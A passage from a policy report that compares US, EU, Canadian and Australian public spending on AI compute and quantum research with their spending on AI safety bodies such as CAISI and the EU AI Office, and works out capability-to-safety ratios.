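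The bill's $20 million a year is $7 million less than the administration requested for 2027. If appropriators treated the authorised level as a ceiling, the bill could hold CAISI's budget down. This helps explain why two senior Republicans wanted a higher figure. Obernolte said the centre would have too many responsibilities for $20 million. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also supported an increase but did not want the funding question to endanger the bill. When he withdrew the $100 million amendment, Obernolte conceded that nobody could yet know "exactly how much money is required to allow CAISI to do its job".

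A larger authorisation would not have guaranteed the money. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress authorised $18.9 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027. The administration requested $4 billion, or 79% less, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The House bill would provide $7 billion, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), and the Senate bill would provide $8.8 billion, still less than half of the authorised amount.

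CAISI has support outside Congress. In April, the advocacy group ARI and 25 other organisations, including universities and technology companies, asked House appropriators to give NIST and CAISI more money, but did not name a sum (ARI, 2026).

### The Genesis Mission and its $5 billion

The largest new item on the capability side is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order requires the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data with AI systems. The goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

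On 22 July 2026 the administration announced "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" to the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes contributions from more than 15 agencies to research challenges. The 18 it lists include childhood cancer, the electricity grid, nuclear weapons materials and the early detection of biological threats. None concerns the risks of AI itself, so it is reasonable to treat the whole programme as capability spending.

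The White House did not say what period the $5 billion covers or break it down by agency. It counted datasets and research facilities as well as grants, and at least some of these already existed. The Interior Department's part, for example, consists of combining "its ongoing data collection efforts". Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the money would come from the budgets of NSF, NASA and other agencies. On the same day, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. Most of the $5 billion is therefore probably being moved to AI from other research.

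Several agencies gave figures for their own contributions:

| Agency and purpose | Sum | Years covered |
|---|---|---|
| Defense, research challenges | over $200m | fiscal 2026 |
| Defense, research challenges | over $1.3bn | fiscal 2027 |
| NSF, 20 automated laboratories | $400m | four years |
| NSF, data centres for research and planning grants | $83m | not stated |
| NSF, datasets for AI | $100m | not stated |
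| Energy, first 278 projects | $293m | not stated |
| NASA | over $100m | "next few years" |

These amounts add up to about $2.5 billion, half of the headline figure. Defense accounts for $1.5 billion, nearly all in a fiscal year for which Congress had not yet passed a budget. The Defense and NSF sums come from Skinner (2026), written for SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy. The NASA estimate comes from the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

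Reports of the Energy figure differ. Skinner reported that the 278 projects would share up to $5 billion, but MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* put the research funding at $293 million. The lower figure is much more likely. It is about $1 million per project, a normal size for a research grant, while $5 billion would mean $18 million each and would leave nothing in the White House total for the other agencies.

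The Department of Energy also announced $320 million for AI-for-science projects in December 2025, most of it for national laboratories, according to Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*. In July 2025, a tax and spending law had given the department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and another $115 million for AI work at its nuclear security arm. The December awards may have drawn on that money, so adding the two together could count some of it twice.

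Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, describes Genesis as a redirection of the Energy Department's resources that began without additional funding, and writes that the $293 million "was not new investment". Redirected money does not increase the US science budget, but the safety ratio compares what governments spend money on, so a dollar moved from chemistry to AI counts in full.

Companies have also contributed to the Genesis Mission. In July, AIP reported about $800 million from members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, including $40 million from Google in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units in which companies charge for using their models. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the total had reached $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits by October, including contributions from Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Anthropic.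 The ratio should exclude these contributions, as it should the company credits for Britain's biosecurity programme.

### Computing for researchers

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives academic researchers and students access to computing, data and software that they could not otherwise afford. It began as a pilot in 2024 and received $30 million for fiscal 2026, three times CAISI's allocation. The House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill to put NAIRR into law on the same day it approved the CAISI bill. Obernolte, who sponsored both bills, argued that without shared computing, advanced AI research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. Nobody has published how much of the resource goes to AI safety research.

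NSF is also building a Leadership-Class Computing Facility, led by the University of Texas at Austin. The administration requested $81.5 million to continue construction in 2027. The facility is for general scientific research, and NSF's request describes it as a source of computing and data analysis, with no particular focus on AI.

The Energy Department's machines are far larger. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, cost about $600 million, or 60 times CAISI's 2026 budget. It mostly runs simulations of things like materials, stars and the climate, but it can also train AI models. The department has since given the Genesis name to several machines designed for AI. According to Lockwood, Lux at Oak Ridge and Equinox at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago will each have about 10,000 GPUs. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, the chips for each machine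 would cost about $300 million.

That is not enough reason to count $600 million as federal spending, however. Lux and a third machine, Solstice, run on Oracle's cloud infrastructure, so Oracle may bear part of the cost, and the government may pay for computing time instead of buying the hardware. Payments for computing time would appear in the budget as a running cost over several years.

Other agencies have supercomputers too. For fiscal 2026, Congress told NASA to spend at least $50 million on high-end computing and gave the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs the US weather service, $45 million for research supercomputing. The ratios below exclude both amounts because the machines mainly serve space science and weather forecasting.

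### Quantum research

Congress set up the National Quantum Initiative in 2018 to coordinate research across several agencies, and authorised about $1.2 billion for the first five years. Most of those authorisations ended in 2023, but the programmes continued because Congress can appropriate money for research without renewing the authorisation. The proposed reauthorisation act would renew and extend programmes that already have funding.

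NIST's quantum funding rose from $62 million in fiscal 2025 to $90 million in 2026, and the administration proposed returning it to $62 million in 2027. The administration also requested $231.2 million for quantum information science at NSF, a decrease from 2025 according to the House Science Committee's briefing. Yet Government Executive reported that the same budget boosted quantum research. Both can be true if the increase is at other agencies. The White House said the Departments of Energy and Defense will use AI to speed up quantum technology, including work on the first error-corrected quantum computer useful for science.

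Some of the Genesis money will therefore go to quantum research. Adding a separate quantum total for Energy or Defense to the $5 billion could count the same grants twice. The calculations below include only quantum funding from NIST and NSF, which is clearly separate from Energy's and Defense's contributions to Genesis. They exclude any federal grants to quantum companies or stakes in them.

### Safety research outside CAISI

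CAISI's budget understates what the federal government spends on AI safety. The rest of NIST's AI funding, about $46 million in 2026, supports work such as the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many organisations use. Some of this money pays for safety research, and some for general work on measuring AI performance.

Other agencies fund research on specific dangers. NSF has made grants for systems that remain safe in unfamiliar situations. DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, has funded defences against inputs designed to fool AI systems. Its counterpart in the intelligence agencies has funded ways to detect hidden backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. The Energy Department's nuclear security arm has tested whether AI models could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

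The federal budget has no single heading for AI safety work, and much of it is funded through larger programmes, so there is no reliable total. But the total could easily exceed CAISI's budget. The administration requested $655.2 million for AI research at NSF in 2027. If a tenth of that went to safety, it would come to $66 million, more than six times CAISI's 2026 allocation. A tenth is only an illustration, but even 2% would be $13 million, which is still more than CAISI's allocation.

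Grants to universities belong in a total for safety research, even though they are no substitute for a government team that can test an unreleased model and brief the White House on the result.

### The safety ratio for fiscal 2026

The table compares three measures of capability spending with CAISI's $10 million and with NIST's entire AI budget of $56 million. The NIST budget is the best available estimate of all identifiable safety spending. It includes some work that isn't safety and leaves out safety spending at other agencies, so the errors partly offset each other.

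| Capability spending counted | $ million | Ratio, CAISI alone | Ratio, all NIST AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, and quantum research at NIST and NSF | 351 | 35 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| The same, plus Energy's and Defense's commitments to Genesis | 1,164 | 116 to 1 | 21 to 1 |
| The same, plus the rest of NSF's AI research | 1,789 | 179 to 1 | 32 to 1 |

The middle row is the most useful and the closest to the method used for Britain, which left out UKRI's general AI research because no breakdown was available. The Genesis figure of $813 million is the sum of $320 million and $293 million from Energy and $200 million from Defense.

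NSF did not publish AI and quantum figures for 2026, so the table uses its 2027 requests. These probably understate the money available in 2026, because both are below the 2025 level, while NSF's total budget fell by only 3% between 2025 and 2026. Actual spending could still be lower. Kovac reported that members of Congress asked Kratsios at the July hearing about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government had held up.

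Energy's $613 million is the weakest part of the calculation because it consists of announced awards, which may pay out over several years, while CAISI's money is for one year. If the awards run for three years, the middle row falls to $756 million, and the ratio is 76 to 1 with CAISI alone and 13 to 1 with all of NIST's AI work. But the table omits Energy's supercomputers. A machine that cost as much as Frontier would add $120 million a year over five years, raising the ratio for CAISI alone by 12.

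Uncertainty about safety spending has an even larger effect. If a tenth of NSF's AI research counted as safety, in addition to all of NIST's AI work, the ratio in the middle row would drop below 10 to 1, from 21 to 1. The US ratio could plausibly be anywhere between about 10 to 1 and well over 100 to 1, mostly because people disagree about what counts as safety spending. The Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force that Trump announced in October 2026, does not affect these figures, because fiscal 2026 had already ended.

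A large increase for CAISI may not lower the ratio in 2027. Three of the capability items have figures for both years: quantum research at NIST, quantum research at NSF (using the 2027 request for both years) and Defense's share of Genesis. Their total would rise from $521 million to $1.59 billion, almost entirely because of Defense. Even if CAISI received the full $27 million that the administration wants, the ratio for these items would be 59 to 1, up from 52 to 1. It would be 159 to 1 if CAISI's budget stayed at $10 million, and 16 to 1 if CAISI received the $100 million in Obernolte's withdrawn amendment.

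## What do the European Union and its member states spend?

The EU budget can supply up to €4.12 billion between 2021 and 2027 for supercomputers, AI computing and quantum technology, or about €590 million a year. The EU also employs about 70 people to enforce its AI law and study the most advanced models, and it pays outside experts to help them. This work costs perhaps €11 million a year, but that is an estimate because the EU budget has no separate line for AI safety. The computing and quantum funding is about 55 times as large. Larger European figures, such as €30 billion for AI "gigafactories", combine EU money with national contributions and private investment that may never arrive.

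### A regulator that also tests models

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. AISI and CAISI mostly rely on AI companies to cooperate, but since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to compel companies to do so. It can demand documents, examine a model and its source code, and order a company to fix a model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

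Because of these powers, a test result may end up as evidence in a legal case, so the Office's budget has to pay for lawyers and case managers as well as scientists. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists roles for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. The law also makes companies assess their own models at their own expense, and some people argue that this reduces the need for public safety spending.

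The European Commission lists six units in the AI Office. One handles regulation and compliance, another handles AI safety, and the other four deal with robotics, innovation policy, AI for social good, and health. Counting the whole Office as a safety body would therefore include people whose job is to promote AI.

The Centre for Future Generations argued in 2024 that the AI Office might be badly suited to serve as a safety institute, because the Commission had designed it to enforce the AI Act and added the other role later. More than 100 days after its launch, the Office had no head of its safety unit and no chief scientist.

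### What the AI Office costs

In mid-2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The regulation and safety units together employed 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

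The Office has grown more slowly than planned. In May 2024 the Commission expected it to have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported just over 125 staff and plans to recruit another 35 by the end of the year.

The Commission now hopes to add about 40 people to the two units in 2027. They would start on one-year contracts, which the Commission could extend to six years in total. The jobs depend on the EU's 2027 budget and on its next long-term budget, so the Commission may postpone or cancel them. Christoph considers the Office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate" and cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose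 models.

A 2026 amendment to the AI Act also expanded the Office's duties to include supervising AI systems built on their provider's own model, as well as those built into very large online platforms and search engines. In the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), officials estimated that this would take 53 full-time posts, 15 of which the Office could fill by moving existing staff. The 40 jobs advertised in July 2026 may be largely the remaining 38 posts.

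Officials also estimated that member states would need 117 posts to do this work separately. Centralising it moves the cost from national budgets to the EU budget and probably lowers the total. A comparison of EU spending alone would show an increase in safety spending even though Europe as a whole was paying fewer supervisors.

The Commission expected to pay about €5.8 million in 2027 for the 53 posts, or €109,000 each. At that rate, the 71 people in the regulation and safety units cost about €7.8 million a year. This estimate leaves out offices, travel and computing, but is probably the right order of magnitude.

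Outside contracts come on top. The Commission put out a €9.08 million tender for technical help with assessing the risks of general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of its six lots cover specific dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- risks to society more broadly, which the tender calls "sociotechnical"

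The contractors will run workshops on how each kind of harm might happen and develop tests for it. A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI won the first lot, according to SecureBio (2026), a group member specialising in biological threats. SecureBio already had a similar contract with CAISI, which fits Christoph's observation that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. The consultancy Technopolis Group is working on the sociotechnical risks.

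If the contracts run for three years, they cost about €3 million a year, which brings the total with staff costs to €10.8 million a year. As a rough check, the Office's initial €46.5 million spread over 2024 to 2027 would be €11.6 million a year. But that money may have been for the whole Office, and the Commission did not tie it to those four years.

The biggest gap in the estimate is research. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, has separate budget lines for supercomputing, chips and communications networks, but none for AI safety. Grants for safety research would mostly come from its general line for digital technology, industry and space, which has €1.27 billion for 2027 in *Financial Programming 2026-2027*. If 1% of that went to AI safety, that €12.7 million would exceed the estimated cost of the two units and the contracts combined.

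### Supercomputers and AI factories

Most EU money for public compute goes through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership between the EU, European governments and private members that buys and runs supercomputers. The EU pays half and the participating states pay the other half (Davies and Vipra, 2024, *Mapping global approaches to public compute*).

The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) sets the current limit on the EU's half:

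| EU programme | Maximum contribution to EuroHPC |
|---|---|
| Digital Europe | €2,142.3m |
| Horizon Europe | €1,660m |
| Connecting Europe Facility | €320m |
| **Total** | **€4,122.3m** |

The January 2026 law raised the ceiling on the EU's contribution by just over €1 billion, from €3.08 billion. Participating states must at least match the EU's contribution, so the public total could exceed €8.2 billion. Like an American authorisation, the law only sets a ceiling, and the money comes from the EU's annual budgets.

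Digital Europe, a programme for putting digital technology into use, also pays for the AI safety contracts, according to Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels*. The same programme can give EuroHPC about 236 times as much as the contracts are worth. Some of its money pays for AI Office staff, so its overall split between EuroHPC and AI safety is less extreme.

EuroHPC's machines serve many kinds of science, not only AI. They include JUPITER in Germany, one of the ten most powerful supercomputers in the world, according to the EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Europe's second exascale machine, Alice Recoque in France, is due in 2027.

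EuroHPC also supports 19 "AI factories" in 16 member states. These factories give start-ups, smaller firms and researchers computing time, training and technical help. They are attached to supercomputers, so adding their cost to the supercomputers' cost could count the same hardware twice.

### Who pays for the gigafactories?

On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids to build up to seven AI gigafactories, each with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. The gigafactories are meant to train frontier models, and the Commission wants them running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

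The EU has opened bidding for seven AI gigafactories, which are expected to take €30 billion in investment. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that about €10 billion would come from the EU and member states and €20 billion from private investors, but that only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* uses only the public share in its headline.

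EU law limits the EU's contribution to 17% of the capital cost of each gigafactory's computing infrastructure. The states taking part must at least match the EU's share, and the companies building the site pay the rest, along with all running costs, such as electricity and staff. The Commission expects a gigafactory to cost between €3 billion and €5 billion. If the computing infrastructure cost €4 billion, the EU would pay at most €680 million. If national governments paid the same amount, the companies would pay the remaining €2.64 billion of the capital cost.

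At the 17% limit, the EU would contribute €5.1 billion of the full €30 billion. If member states matched that, public funding would total €10.2 billion, which fits the announced public total. But €5.1 billion is more than the entire EuroHPC ceiling for 2021 to 2027, which also has to cover the supercomputers and AI factories. The law allows extra EU contributions above the ceiling, and much of this money would probably have to come from the next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

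The €1 billion already committed is about the same size as the January increase in the ceiling and is probably mostly the same money, although €160 million of the higher ceiling is for quantum research. Adding the €1 billion to the €4.12 billion could therefore count the same money twice.

National contributions are also hard to separate from EU money. A government can pay its share of a gigafactory with grants it received from the EU's pandemic recovery fund or regional funds, and the payment still counts as a national contribution. Governments had to commit to their share before bidding opened, but each has to pay only if EuroHPC selects a site in its territory.

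The EU gets computing time in proportion to its contribution, and public bodies can use its share free of charge. Some of that time could support safety work, such as the AI Office's testing of models. But the regulation does not guarantee the office a fixed share, unlike Britain's Compute Roadmap, which guarantees one for AISI.

### Quantum technology and the next EU budget

The €4.12 billion already includes the €160 million for quantum research through EuroHPC. EuroHPC opened six more calls for quantum projects in August 2026 (EuroHPC JU, *Six New Quantum Calls Launched by the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*, 2026). In November it chose 16 companies for the first phase of a competition to build European quantum computers (EuroHPC JU, *16 European Startups Selected for the Quantum Grand Challenge*, 2026).

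The EU also funds quantum research outside EuroHPC. In its Quantum Europe Strategy of July 2025, the Commission put Europe's total public investment in quantum over the previous five years at more than €11 billion, the great majority of it from member states. Counting all of that as the EU's own spending would make its safety ratio look far higher than it is.

The strategy also included a plan for a Quantum Act, a law to support the industry. Any EU money for quantum under the Act would have to come from the EU budget, so adding it to the budget's digital or research funding could count it twice.

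The Commission proposed a long-term budget for 2028 to 2034 in the same month. It includes €51.5 billion for "digital leadership", about €7.4 billion a year, compared with about €8.2 billion for Digital Europe over the whole of 2021 to 2027. The two are not exactly comparable because the new heading would replace parts of several programmes, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission 2028-2034 budget proposal includes substantial increase for cyber, digital programmes* also describes the rise as substantial. Member states and the European Parliament have to agree on the final amounts. The heading covers far more than AI, so it does not show how the EU would divide its money between compute and safety.

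### France

At a summit in February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France. All of it was private, according to a record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. At the same summit, the European Commission's president promised that the EU would "mobilise" €200 billion. Companies and investors had pledged most of that money too, so neither figure belongs in a comparison of public budgets.

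The French state itself spends much less. It put about €1.3 billion into the first phase of its national AI strategy, from 2018 to 2022. The Cour des comptes (2025), France's public auditor, found that the priorities, budget and timetable of the second phase then changed considerably, as public finances tightened and the government moved money towards generative AI. France's announcements are therefore a poor guide to its later spending.

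The French government has also put €360 million into new AI research centres, according to a dossier from the *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025). The Alice Recoque supercomputer will cost roughly €550 million, half of it from EuroHPC. France's 2021 quantum plan was worth €1.8 billion over five years, with about €1 billion from the state and the rest from the EU and private sources.

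France's safety body is INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, which the government launched in early 2025. INESIA is a network of existing organisations, including the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and the testing laboratory LNE. Its members' budgets also cover much other work, so INESIA's share is hard to identify. In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations likewise listed the funding for an AI evaluation centre run by Inria and LNE as "unclear". None of the French sums above includes an identifiable amount for INESIA, so a French safety ratio cannot be calculated.

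The French state's part of the quantum plan averaged about €200 million a year. To match Britain's ratio of 9.7 to 1 on quantum alone, France would need to spend about €21 million a year on safety, and more if compute were included.

### Germany

In 2023 the German federal government set out plans to spend about €3 billion on quantum technology up to 2026, with around €2.2 billion coming from ministries and the rest from publicly funded research institutions. That is about €750 million a year, more than the EU's average contribution to EuroHPC.

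JUPITER cost about €500 million, including several years of operation. EuroHPC paid half, and the other €250 million was German public spending, shared by the federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. In 2020 the federal government raised planned spending on its AI strategy from €3 billion to €5 billion by 2025. The strategy covers research, skills and business support as well as computing, and part of the money may have paid for safety research.

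Germany joined the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, but the Centre for Future Generations left Germany out of its comparison that year because the country had not announced substantial details. Several German public bodies do related work. The Federal Office for Information Security studies attacks on AI systems, and the German Aerospace Center has an Institute for AI Safety and Security, which works mainly on making AI dependable in vehicles, aircraft and other machines. Most of this research does not involve testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

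Germany, like France, has no separate safety figure to compare with these plans. To match Britain's ratio on quantum alone, Germany would have to spend about €77 million a year on safety, somewhat more than AISI's planned £60 million. Unless it spends more on safety than AISI does, its ratio is almost certainly higher than Britain's.

### The safety ratio

The table starts with EU money alone and then adds the other contributions. Safety spending is €10.8 million a year throughout the table, which covers the AI Office's regulation and safety units and their outside contracts.

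| Capability spending counted | € million a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| EU contribution to EuroHPC | 589 | 55 to 1 |
| The same, plus matching money from participating states | 1,178 | 109 to 1 |
| The same, plus other public money for gigafactories | 2,778 | 257 to 1 |
| The same, plus private investment in gigafactories | 6,778 | 628 to 1 |

The calculation spreads EuroHPC's money evenly over seven years and the gigafactory money over five. It also assumes that the first two rows already include €2 billion of the €10 billion in public gigafactory money, made up of the €1 billion committed so far and an equal amount from member states.

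The first ratio is the best of the four because both figures come from the EU budget. The others add national and private money to capability spending but not to safety spending. A ratio that includes national money for supercomputers should also include spending on INESIA, German safety research and the national authorities that enforce the AI Act, and one that includes private investment in gigafactories should also include what AI companies spend on making their models safe.

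Even the first ratio depends heavily on what counts as safety. Counting only the safety unit and the contracts raises it to 80 to 1, and counting the whole AI Office lowers it to 32 to 1. If 1% of Horizon Europe's general digital, industry and space line went to AI safety, the ratio would fall to 25 to 1. Excluding EuroHPC's work for other sciences would also lower the ratio, while including the EU's other quantum research would raise it.

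The 40 new jobs would cost about €4 million a year and reduce the ratio from 55:1 to about 40:1. But if the EU also paid its full 17% share of €30 billion of gigafactories, its capability spending would rise by about €820 million a year, and the ratio would be 95:1 even with the new staff.

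## What do Canada, Australia, India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore spend?

In April 2024 Canada promised C$2 billion for AI computing and C$50 million for a safety institute in the same announcement, a ratio of 40 to 1. Later funding has lowered the ratio to about 28 to 1 for compute, or 32 to 1 including quantum technology. India's ratio is more than 200 to 1 for compute alone. Singapore's is roughly 26 to 1. Australia's depends mostly on how one counts the shares and loans in a deal with a single quantum company. Japan and South Korea have placed their safety bodies inside larger agencies, which makes the cost of those bodies hard to separate out.

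### Canada's 2024 package

The Prime Minister of Canada, then Justin Trudeau, announced C$2.4 billion of AI measures shortly before the 2024 budget. The department in charge, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, lists five parts:

- C$2 billion for computing
- C$200 million for regional agencies to support AI start-ups and the use of AI
- C$100 million to help small and medium-sized firms build and use AI
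- C$50 million for workers whom AI may affect
- C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute

These amounts add up to the announced total. The periods also match, which is rare. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Federal Budget 2024* gives five years for the compute money, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025) gives the same for the institute. Canada therefore planned to spend an average of C$400 million a year on compute and C$10 million a year on the institute, a ratio of 40 to 1. Adding the money for start-ups and smaller firms to the capability side raises the ratio to 46 to 1. The support for workers belongs on neither side of the comparison.

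Only part of the C$2 billion buys machines for public use. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Securing Canada’s Global AI Advantage* (2026) breaks it down:

| Programme | C$ million |
|---|---|
| AI Compute Challenge, to build up private AI companies | 700 |
| AI Compute Access Fund, to help firms pay for computing time | 300 |
| Canadian-owned public supercomputer | 705 |
| Secure computing facility led by two government bodies | 95 |
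| Near-term upgrades to research computing | 200 |
| **Total** | **2,000** |

The last three items, worth C$1 billion, pay for public infrastructure and total 20 times the institute's funding. Adding the Access Fund raises the ratio to 26 to 1. The Compute Challenge is industrial policy, but it is also capability spending, so the right ratio for the whole package is 40 to 1.

### What Canada has added since

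The 2025 budget contained C$925.6 million over five years for public AI infrastructure, but BetaKit's *Minister Solomon* reported that C$800 million of this came from the previous year's compute strategy. The supercomputer and the secure facility together cost exactly that much, so the budget probably repackaged those two projects and added C$125.6 million. Adding the two headline sums counts the C$800 million twice and gives C$2.9 billion for compute, a ratio of almost 59 to 1. Without the double counting, the ratio was 42.5 to 1.

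The same budget included C$334.3 million over five years for quantum technology. Up to C$92 million of this is for the first phase of a programme to keep Canadian quantum companies in the country, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon announces major new quantum initiative* (2025). The quantum funding alone averages about C$67 million a year, nearly seven times the safety institute's original annual budget.

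The Canadian government announced its first increase in AI safety funding in June 2026. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) promises another C$50 million for the institute to track new risks, do technical research and evaluate AI models, and another C$700 million for the Compute Access Fund. The strategy gives no end date for the institute's money, so it is unclear whether the institute's annual budget will double.

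The institute's total doubled, but its share of the package barely changed. The strategy contained C$2.3 billion in spending, according to *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (Riehl, 2026), and the institute's share was 2.2%, compared with 2.1% of the 2024 package. The ratio of compute to safety within the new money was only 14 to 1, mostly because the government had moved money from computing to getting firms to use AI, including C$500 million for a regional programme. It also planned a C$500 million fund to finance Canadian AI companies.

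The 2026 budget, in November, allocated C$176 million over five years to a new regulator for online safety and personal data (Nichols, 2026, *Ottawa earmarks $176 million to establish online super regulator*). The regulator may deal with some harms from AI, such as deepfakes, but its remit is much wider and testing frontier models is a different job, so it is best left out of the safety total. Including it would cut Canada's ratio by almost two-thirds, as the last row shows.

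| Canadian money counted | Capability (C$m) | Safety (C$m) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 compute and safety institute | 2,000 | 50 | 40 to 1 |
| The same, plus new compute money in the 2025 budget | 2,126 | 50 | 42.5 to 1 |
| The same, plus compute and safety money in the 2026 strategy | 2,826 | 100 | 28 to 1 |
| The same, plus quantum money in the 2025 budget | 3,160 | 100 | 32 to 1 |
| The same, with the new regulator counted as safety | 3,160 | 276 | 11 to 1 |

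The fourth row is the best estimate for Canada. It assumes that the 2026 money, like the rest, will be spent over about five years. If the government spends the institute's new C$50 million faster than the compute money, the ratio will be lower at first and higher later. The table leaves out Canada's older National Quantum Strategy, worth C$360 million over seven years from 2021, which overlaps with only part of this period.

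### A promise with no price

The table can't include what may be Canada's largest compute commitment. In the 2026 budget, the government said it would help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 megawatts of computing through "backstops and offtake agreements". An offtake agreement is a promise to buy what a project will produce, and a backstop is a guarantee to step in if another buyer fails to pay.

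The Canadian government's 500-megawatt pledge is meant to help start-ups that data centre developers turn away. Developers need customers to sign large contracts before banks will lend them the money to build, and they prefer big foreign companies with strong credit ratings to young Canadian firms. The government seems to be planning to group start-ups together and guarantee their purchases, according to Scott (2026), in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*. The pledge is large, since Canada has about 300 megawatts of AI data centre capacity, but the 500 megawatts could be spread over several projects and years.

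If the start-ups pay their bills, the guarantee could cost taxpayers almost nothing. At the prices assumed earlier for a public data centre, 500 megawatts would run 500,000 chips costing $15 billion, excluding cooling. If a tenth of the buyers failed and the government had to cover their share of the chips, it would owe $1.5 billion, many times what it has promised the safety institute. The sensible figure to use in the ratio is the expected loss, rather than zero or the full $15 billion, but nobody can estimate it until the government publishes the terms.

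### How much of the Canadian money has gone out

The safety institute has a small office inside the innovation department and pays others to do much of its research. One stream of research goes through CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, and the other through the National Research Council, a government agency. The government awarded CIFAR C$27 million for its stream, which presumably leaves up to C$23 million of the original budget for the Council's projects and the office.

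*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR put C$2.4 million into 12 projects in 2025. That is less than half of the C$5.4 million a year it would spend if it spread the C$27 million evenly over five years. The institute's total spending was higher, because the Council had started 13 projects of its own, including work on detecting deepfakes and on the risks of autonomous agents. New grant programmes also tend to start slowly.

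The institute has also agreed a C$1 million partnership with AISI to fund alignment research. If that money went into AISI's Alignment Project, it may already be part of the project's £27 million, and an international total should include it only once.

The government has also been slow to allocate compute money. By May 2026, two years after announcing the Access Fund, it had allocated C$66 million of the original C$300 million to 44 projects at smaller firms. This first round was worth more than the safety institute's original budget.

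### Australia and the PsiQuantum deal

Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding. Australian budget measures usually cover four years, which would make the funding about A$7.5 million a year. The institute is part of the federal industry department.

In April 2024 the federal and Queensland governments promised A$940 million, roughly half each, to PsiQuantum, a California company that plans to build a large quantum computer in Brisbane. The federal half, about A$470 million, is 16 times the safety institute's funding. Including Queensland's half would raise the ratio to 31 to 1, but Queensland doesn't fund the institute.

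Even that may overstate the gap, because the A$940 million is a mix of shares, loans and grants. The government doesn't get grants back, but loans are repaid with interest if the borrower survives, and shares may make a profit or become worthless. Australia's main deficit measure, the underlying cash balance, reflects this difference by leaving out loans and share purchases made for policy reasons. A second measure, the headline cash balance, includes them.

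The governments did not give a full breakdown when they announced the deal, but suppose, for illustration, that the federal half consisted of A$200 million in shares, A$200 million in loans and A$70 million in grants. If the government paid a fair market price for the shares, their expected cost is nil, because it swapped cash for something worth the same amount. If the loans have a one-in-four chance of total default and the interest only covers the government's own borrowing costs, the expected loss is A$50 million. Adding the grants brings the expected cost to A$120 million, which is 4 times the safety institute's funding, while the full federal amount is 16 times that funding.

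The calculation favors the government. It assumes a fair price, although governments often step in where private investors want better terms, and it ignores the risk to taxpayers. However, PsiQuantum raised money in September 2025 at a valuation of $7 billion, so the public stake may well have gained value on paper.

The A$470 million is the better measure of how much federal money ministers were willing to put at risk on one quantum company. The expected cost, if anyone could work it out from the actual terms, would be a better match for a safety body's running costs, because it measures what taxpayers are likely to lose. A safety institute never returns its funding in cash, so comparing that funding with the face value of an investment makes the institute look cheaper than it is. The same problem affects Britain's Sovereign AI stakes and Canada's planned growth fund.

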